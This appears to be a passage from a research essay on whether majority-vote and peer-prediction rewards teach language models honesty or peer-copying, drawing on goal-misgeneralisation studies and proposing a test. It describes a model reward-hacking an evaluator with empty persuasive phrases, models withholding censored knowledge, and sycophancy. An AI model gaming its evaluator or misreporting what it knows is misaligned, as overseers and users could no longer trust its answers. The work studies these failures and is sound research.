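Most of the gain from voting was therefore in reliability. True labels improved the majority answer almost four times as much.

Training on votes also brought some improvement beyond reliability. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. Training corrected it on 13 of these, about three times the proportion that would change by chance in a new sample, and made it wrong on only 3 of the other 68. The model had not trained on these problems, so it must have applied something it learned elsewhere, possibly a method it already knew but seldom used.

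Gkountouras and colleagues report that after training, their model solved problems it had previously failed in all 32 attempts. This is weaker evidence of new ability than it sounds, because a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all 32 about 72% of the time.

Rahman and colleagues provide the best reason to think that such training mostly brings out what a model already knows. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on eight mathematics problems with true labels, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 32 points. Training on 2,048 problems had achieved no more by the same stage, and eight problems are too few to teach that much mathematics. A larger Qwen model gained 21 points on MATH-500 after they trained it on eight puzzles about graphs.

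The Llama models behaved differently. Trained on eight problems, Llama 3.2 3B reached its maximum reward within 55 steps but gained only 11 points on MATH-500, and its reasoning often failed to support its answers. Rahman and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to the amount of mathematics in each model's earlier training. When they first trained Llama on more mathematical text and then on examples of explicit reasoning, it too began to learn from weak rewards, including rewards derived from its own outputs. Examples that showed only final solutions did not have this effect.

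Most of the successes of training on majority votes involve Qwen models. Some of these models improve at mathematics even with random or incorrect rewards, as both Rahman and colleagues and Wilson and colleagues acknowledge. A gain on a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that the votes carried useful information.

Training a model to give answers it already knows more reliably is still valuable, and it is close to what an honesty reward should do. If a model takes 4 to be the most probable answer but says 3 in four attempts out of ten, training it to say 4 every time makes it more consistently honest. However, its attempts then no longer show how unsure it was. In the earlier calculation, the 60% majority and the 45% mistake both ended at about 98%. Before training, a user could have asked several times and seen different answers. After training, the user would almost always get the same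 answer, whether it was right or wrong.

### From mathematics to facts

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, where wrong answers tend to differ from one another. *LLMs as a Jury* reports how often four models from different companies were right when they all gave the same answer, and shows how much less reliable agreement may be in other subjects.

| Test | Questions with a unanimous answer | Unanimous answers that were right |
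|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 85% | 99.5% |
| OlympiadBench (hard mathematics) | 53% | 92.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 13% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 48% | 70.2% |

If developers used only unanimous answers as pseudo-labels, the strictest possible filter, 30% of the labels on MMLU-Pro would still be wrong. But the panel's overall accuracy was only 37% on GPQA and 46% on MMLU-Pro, which is very low for such recent models, so some of the errors may come from how the questions were presented or marked. The paper reports that two of the six unanimous errors on GPQA were correct answers in an unexpected form. In a third error, all four models gave an energy per mole where the answer key gave it per gram.

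The explanation of why wrong votes cancel is also less convincing for facts. Suppose a model tends to repeat popular misconceptions, such as the broken-mirror superstition. The misconceptions concern different subjects, but every vote for one rewards the same general behaviour of repeating what people commonly say. That could give the errors' gradients a common direction, as the rule about response length did in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, and a larger batch would not remove it.

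Rewarding correct majority answers to some factual questions may also do less to improve answers to others than it does in mathematics. A model that learns to check its algebra on one problem can do the same on the next, but learning the date of one treaty doesn't help it date another. Some useful habits could carry over between factual questions, such as distinguishing superstitions from factual claims, but majority voting would have to reward these habits more often than it rewarded popular mistakes.

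The few results outside mathematics are inconclusive. After Du and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics with majority votes, its accuracy rose from 50.6% to 55.2% on MMLU-Pro and from 32.3% to 36.5% on GPQA. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy fell slightly on both. These benchmarks test reasoning as well as knowledge, and neither was designed around popular misconceptions.

Researchers could test the prediction directly with Wilson and colleagues' method. Before any training, they could take questions with known answers and a common misconception, such as those in TruthfulQA, and measure whether the errors from voting share a direction. If they do, training on majority votes should make a model repeat misconceptions more reliably.

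## Experiments on which goal a trained model carries to new cases

If majority votes favour a misconception and a model learns to repeat it, the reward explains the result. It is harder to know what a model has learned when its peers were right throughout training, because an honest model and one that predicts its peers would give the same answers. Researchers can tell the two apart only in situations where their goals lead to different behaviour. The first tests of this kind used agents in simple video games, where it is easy to see what an agent is heading for.

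### Agents that ran past the reward

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

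In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent trained on 100,000 levels of the game got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with an invisible coin, and the agent's average reward hardly changed, because it had mostly been running into the coin by accident.

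A little variety in the coin's position during training made a large difference to the agent's behaviour. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. Shah and colleagues found that scattering coins over the last fifth of the level was enough to make the agent look for them anywhere. But the amount of variety needed depends on the task. In a maze game with cheese in the top right corner, the agent kept relying on the location until Langosco and colleagues scattered the cheese over quite a large area.

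They also tested which goal an agent would choose when training gave it no reason to prefer either. They trained the agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned to follow colour rather than shape. The reward can't explain this preference, because both goals earned the same reward in training. A language model trained with reliable peers might have a similarly strong leaning, either towards honesty or towards predicting its peers, and developers would have to test it to find out which.

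These games show that goal misgeneralisation can happen, but not how often to expect it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it.

### Following a partner who knows the way

Shah and colleagues describe an example that nobody designed and that is closer to peer prediction. An agent moves around a three-dimensional world and has to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, which changes each time and which the agent doesn't know in advance. It gains reward for going to the right sphere next and loses reward for going to a wrong one. During training it sometimes has a partner, a simple program that visits the spheres in the right order. The partner disappears at random moments, so the agent has to remember the order as well as follow.

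The agent learned to follow its partner, although it never received any reward for following, and usually got the order right at the first attempt. The researchers then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it anyway and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. It could observe its own past rewards, so it had the information to notice the mistake.

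Training a language model with reliable peers would create much the same ambiguity. However, the agent needed its partner because it couldn't know the order at the start, and the alternative to following was risky trial and error. A language model often has its own answer to a question, so if it copied its peers, it would often be setting aside something it already knew. This would be more worrying than the agent's behaviour, but it might also be less likely.

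The agent could also see its partner, whereas a model trained on peer scores usually has to predict what its peers will say, which makes copying harder. But the agent had some practice at prediction too, because an additional training objective taught it to predict its partner's position.

The rewards also differ. The game always rewarded the correct order, but the agent still learned to follow its partner. A peer-prediction score depends on the peers' answers, so when the peers make a mistake during training that the model can learn, the score rewards copying it. According to Shah and colleagues, the agent's original developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners, so that it would learn whom to follow. The equivalent for a language model would be to include peers who are sometimes wrong, and to reward the model for the true answer when they are.

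Shah and colleagues also found a milder example in a language model. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, a prompt with ten example dialogues. In each one, the model's lines requested the values of two unknown letters and then evaluated an expression such as j + o − 6. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when the expression was 6 + 2, it output the question "What's 6?" The examples fitted both the intended rule, "ask for what you need", and an unintended one, "always ask something first", and Gopher's answers followed the unintended rule.

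### From easy questions to hard ones

Peer scores are safest on questions the peers answer correctly, and most of these will be easy. Developers would then rely on the training to carry over to harder questions, which is called easy-to-hard generalisation. Friedl and colleagues include tests of this among the honesty experiments they would like to see. The existing evidence mostly concerns accuracy and is mixed even when all the training answers are correct.

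Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested seven models on six benchmarks. They used the results of thousands of other models to estimate how difficult each question was, with a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model has an 88% chance of answering a question correctly if its ability is 2 points above the question's difficulty, and a 12% chance if its ability is 2 points below. The researchers sorted each benchmark's questions into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each group, then tested that copy on the other nine.

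Training helped most on questions about as difficult as the training questions, and helped less as the difference in difficulty grew. On MMLU-Pro, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the easiest group of questions did well on neighbouring groups, but much worse on the harder half of the questions. When the difference was large, accuracy sometimes fell below that of the untrained model. On ARC, however, training on one group hardly helped with any other. On GSM8K, the Qwen models generalised moderately well, but the Llama models mostly did not.

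Earlier studies reported more encouraging results. Kordi and colleagues cite two from 2024. Hase and colleagues found that training on easy questions prepared models for hard ones almost as well as training on hard questions did, and Sun and colleagues found that reward models can generalise from easy tasks to hard ones even when language models do not. Kordi and colleagues think such studies may have overestimated generalisation from easy to hard, because the studies used human measures of difficulty and divided the questions into only two or three levels.

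That criticism is less damaging if the aim is to get true answers to questions that people can't check. Kordi and colleagues found that the questions that are hard for models are often not the ones that seem hard to people. For example, the number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on GSM8K, but at −0.08 on another mathematics benchmark. Human ability limits supervision, so human measures of difficulty are arguably more relevant here, and the hopeful results should count for more. Human measures are still an imperfect guide, because a question can be hard to answer but easy to check.

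A model may also get a hard question wrong because it doesn't know the answer, and such a mistake isn't evidence about its goal. A fall below the untrained model's accuracy is more suggestive, since the model used to get some of those questions right. But the fall could also be a side effect of training five times over on a small group of questions (about 76 to 1,200, depending on the benchmark). To detect goal misgeneralisation, researchers would have to check whether the new mistakes fit a rival goal, such as giving the answer that most people would give.

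### Does honesty carry over?

Ordinary fine-tuning can make a model less honest on questions unlike those it trained on. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) describes models that, after fine-tuning, invent plausible answers to questions beyond their knowledge instead of expressing uncertainty. In one experiment, a model's honesty fell markedly after it was fine-tuned on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. A probe of the model's internal activity could still be used to identify which questions lay beyond its knowledge, and its honesty returned within a few steps of training to restore it.

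If every question in the training data has an answer, the data fit both "answer correctly" and "always give an answer", which may explain this result. The model could still distinguish what it could answer from what it couldn't, but its answers no longer showed this. The same is probably true of the deceptive model that Qiu and colleagues repaired. This should make such models easier to repair, but developers first have to notice the problem, and they need examples of honest answers to fix it.

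#### Models that hold back what they know

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), researchers fine-tuned two Qwen models, which already avoided giving honest answers on censored subjects, on examples of honest answers. Many of these answers came after an instruction to be dishonest. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary chat data, also led to high honesty scores, but a version of Alpaca with answers from DeepSeek, a Chinese model, barely changed the scores. The researchers suggest that the original Alpaca data may have led the models to adopt non-Chinese values.

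If so, a model could score higher on honesty because it has learned to answer as the writers of its training data would, and those writers happened to be more candid on the censored subjects, rather than because it has learned to report what it knows. Peer scores have the same ambiguity. The DeepSeek result doesn't settle which explanation is right, because DeepSeek's answers may also have been worse examples of honesty. But it shows the value of changing who supplies the training answers, which a test of peer prediction could also do.

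The researchers could score these models because they knew the facts the models were withholding. Developers who train on questions they can't check won't be able to score their models this way.

#### A small change of prompt

Mytsyk and colleagues tested whether training against sycophancy still works when the prompt changes. One prompt asks only for a true/false answer, and the other also asks for a forecast of how many people would answer "true". The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changes when a user pressures the model. Pinpoint tuning adjusts only the few parts of a model that contribute most to sycophancy.

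| Training method | Uses correct answers | With the training prompt | With the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Truth Serum reward | No | +20 | +13 |
| Reward for correct answers | Yes | +22 | +17 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | Yes | +22 | +22 |
| Pinpoint tuning | Yes | +19 | −12 |

The gains from the truth serum carried over to the other prompt about as well as those from rewarding correct answers. Pinpoint tuning failed to carry over even though it used correct answers, so correct answers don't guarantee good generalisation. This failure looks more like incompetence than a goal of pleasing the user, because accuracy with the other prompt also fell by 15 points when the user expressed no opinion.

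These results provide little evidence about distinguishing questions. A new prompt format is a small change, and training already included pressure from the user. The peers were also samples from the model itself, so the test could not separate what the model believed from what its peers would usually say.

#### Learning to persuade the evaluator

A model can also learn ways of gaming a reward that would work on almost any question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), one model writes solutions, and its reward depends on how an evaluator model answers questions about them, such as whether they are correct. The researchers used the same model in both roles and continued training long after accuracy had stopped improving. Accuracy eventually dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had begun to include empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion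 is that this is the correct answer", or to state the final answer repeatedly.

This is reward hacking, because the evaluator was already rewarding wrong answers in training. But the phrases aren't specific to any problem, so the model could easily use them on new ones.

Training remained stable when the researchers gave the evaluator the correct answer for 10% of the prompts, and even for 1%. As with the coins in 2% of CoinRun levels, it can apparently be enough if the wrong strategy fails in a small proportion of cases. Like spot checks, this presumably works only if the model can't tell which answers will be checked.

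### Searching for situations where the goals differ

A few well-chosen cases may be enough to teach the intended goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) propose a method that searches for such cases automatically. The method is based on regret, the difference between the most reward an agent could have got in a situation and the reward it got.

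Suppose a mouse earns 1 for finding cheese, and the cheese is in the top-left corner of 99% of mazes. A mouse that always goes to that corner earns 0.99 on average, so its average regret is 0.01. Training is never perfect, and if it stops within 0.02 of the best possible average, it may produce this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that ordinary training can produce an agent with the wrong goal if the proportion of situations that distinguish the wrong goal from the intended one is no larger than the tolerance, which is 0.02 here.

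The researchers propose minimising the worst regret instead of the average. A second algorithm, the adversary, selects the mazes where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 in any maze where it misses the cheese, so the adversary would keep selecting such mazes until the mouse learned to look for the cheese. The researchers prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within 0.02 of the lowest possible, its average reward is within 0.02 of the best possible in any new mixture of the mazes available to the adversary.

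In the grid-world experiments, training on randomly generated mazes led to goal misgeneralisation. Training against an adversary was more robust, but current methods still sometimes fail to find the agent the theory describes.

#### A correct reward where nobody has the answer

The guarantee holds only if the reward is reliable in the situations that distinguish between the goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that in practice rewards may be wrong in these unusual cases. A program can always check whether a mouse in a maze has reached the cheese, but a peer-prediction score provides no comparable check that an answer is true.

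Under this score, an honest model has a regret of 0.603 nats on the earlier trap question, and a model that predicts its peers has none. An adversary that searched for high regret would therefore select the questions on which an honest model loses the most reward, and training on them would make the model less honest.

Developers could instead use trusted answers to the questions the adversary finds. But questions that mislead a varied group of models may well mislead people too. Disagreement between a model and its peers could help identify questions worth checking, but would not show which was right.

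For some distinguishing questions, developers can get the answer another way. A computer can check some proofs, a forecast eventually turns out right or wrong, and developers can withhold from the peers a document that contains the answer. The training would still have to carry over from these questions to ones that developers can't check in these ways.

*CoinRun* describes an agent that kept learning, without reward information, in levels where the coin had moved. It went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. This ability would be very useful for language models, since unanswered questions are plentiful. However, an agent can learn from unlabelled levels only that the coin is no longer at the end of the level, not which of the two the designers wanted it to reach. The method needs a further assumption to choose between them, and an assumption that leads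 an agent to the coin in a game may not lead a language model to favour truth over consensus.

Shah and colleagues also mention the option of keeping several models that fit the training data equally well and asking a person whenever the models disagree. This could prevent mistakes on questions the person can answer, but it again fails on questions that people cannot check.

### A direct test

A limited search found no experiment that directly tests for goal misgeneralisation under a peer-prediction or consensus reward. Such a test would train a model on questions its peers answer correctly, then ask it questions they get wrong.

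Experimenters could compare a model trained on a consensus reward with one trained on true answers to the same questions. If the majority is right on every training question, however, the two rewards are the same, so with the same prompts the training runs would differ only by chance. A model trained on true labels can therefore misgeneralise in the same way if its training includes no questions on which the majority is wrong. To learn whether peers make a difference, experimenters would have to tell the model about them, for example by stating in the prompt whether a panel of named models or an answer key will determine its reward.

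Peer-prediction scores for written reasoning also depend on the wording and the examples, so experimenters could give both models the same prompt and still learn something from comparing them.

The experiment could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a panel of peers, and train only on questions that all of them answer correctly.
2. Set aside several hundred distinguishing questions with known answers, on which most of the peers make the same mistake.
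3. Keep only those that the starting model answers correctly when asked directly, and for which it can also predict the peers' mistake when asked to.
4. Train copies of the starting model on the peer-prediction score, the consensus reward and the true answers.
5. Ask each copy the distinguishing questions, and vary which peers the prompt names.

The third step matters because a model can't report a true answer it hasn't learned, and it may look honest only because it can't predict its peers' answers.

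The next table shows what different goals would lead a model to answer in the final step.

| Peers named in the test prompt | Honest model | Model that predicts the peers named in the prompt | Model that predicts its training peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training peers | True answer | Training peers' mistake | Training peers' mistake |
| Specialists who know the answer | True answer | True answer | Training peers' mistake |
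| A group with a different misconception | True answer | That group's mistake | Training peers' mistake |
| None | True answer | Unclear | Training peers' mistake |

Varying the peers named in the prompt can also work on questions without known answers. If a model changes its answer when only the panel changes, it is probably not just reporting its own belief. But a mention of specialists might prompt any model to reason more carefully, so experimenters should also measure how much the starting model and the model trained on true answers change their answers. A model that never changes its answer isn't necessarily honest, because it may have learned to predict its training peers and ignore the prompt.

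The test needs more than 100 questions. Suppose the model trained on true answers gets 88% of the distinguishing questions right and the model trained on peer scores gets 80%. With 400 questions, the difference is about three times its standard error, so chance would rarely produce it. With 100 questions, it is about one and a half times the standard error, which is inconclusive. Results also vary between training runs, so each reward would need several runs.

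The kind of mistake matters as much as the number. If the additional wrong answers mostly match the peers' mistake, the model has probably learned to predict its peers. If they are scattered among other wrong answers, training has more likely damaged its ability. Shah and colleagues provisionally define a model as capable of a task if it needs only a little tuning to do it well, which suggests a further check. Experimenters could train the model briefly on a few true answers and then ask it other distinguishing questions. A quick recovery, like the one in the HotpotQA experiment, would suggest that the model already knew the answers.

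Further runs could replace 1%, 2% or 5% of the training set with distinguishing questions and reward the true answer on those. If 2% were enough, as in CoinRun, developers could use peer scores for most questions and would need relatively few trusted answers. The test questions would have to be of a different kind from those added to training, because a model might learn that its peers are wrong about superstitions and still copy their mistakes in geometry. Experimenters could therefore add popular misconceptions to the training set and test the model on traps such as the rolling-circle puzzle.
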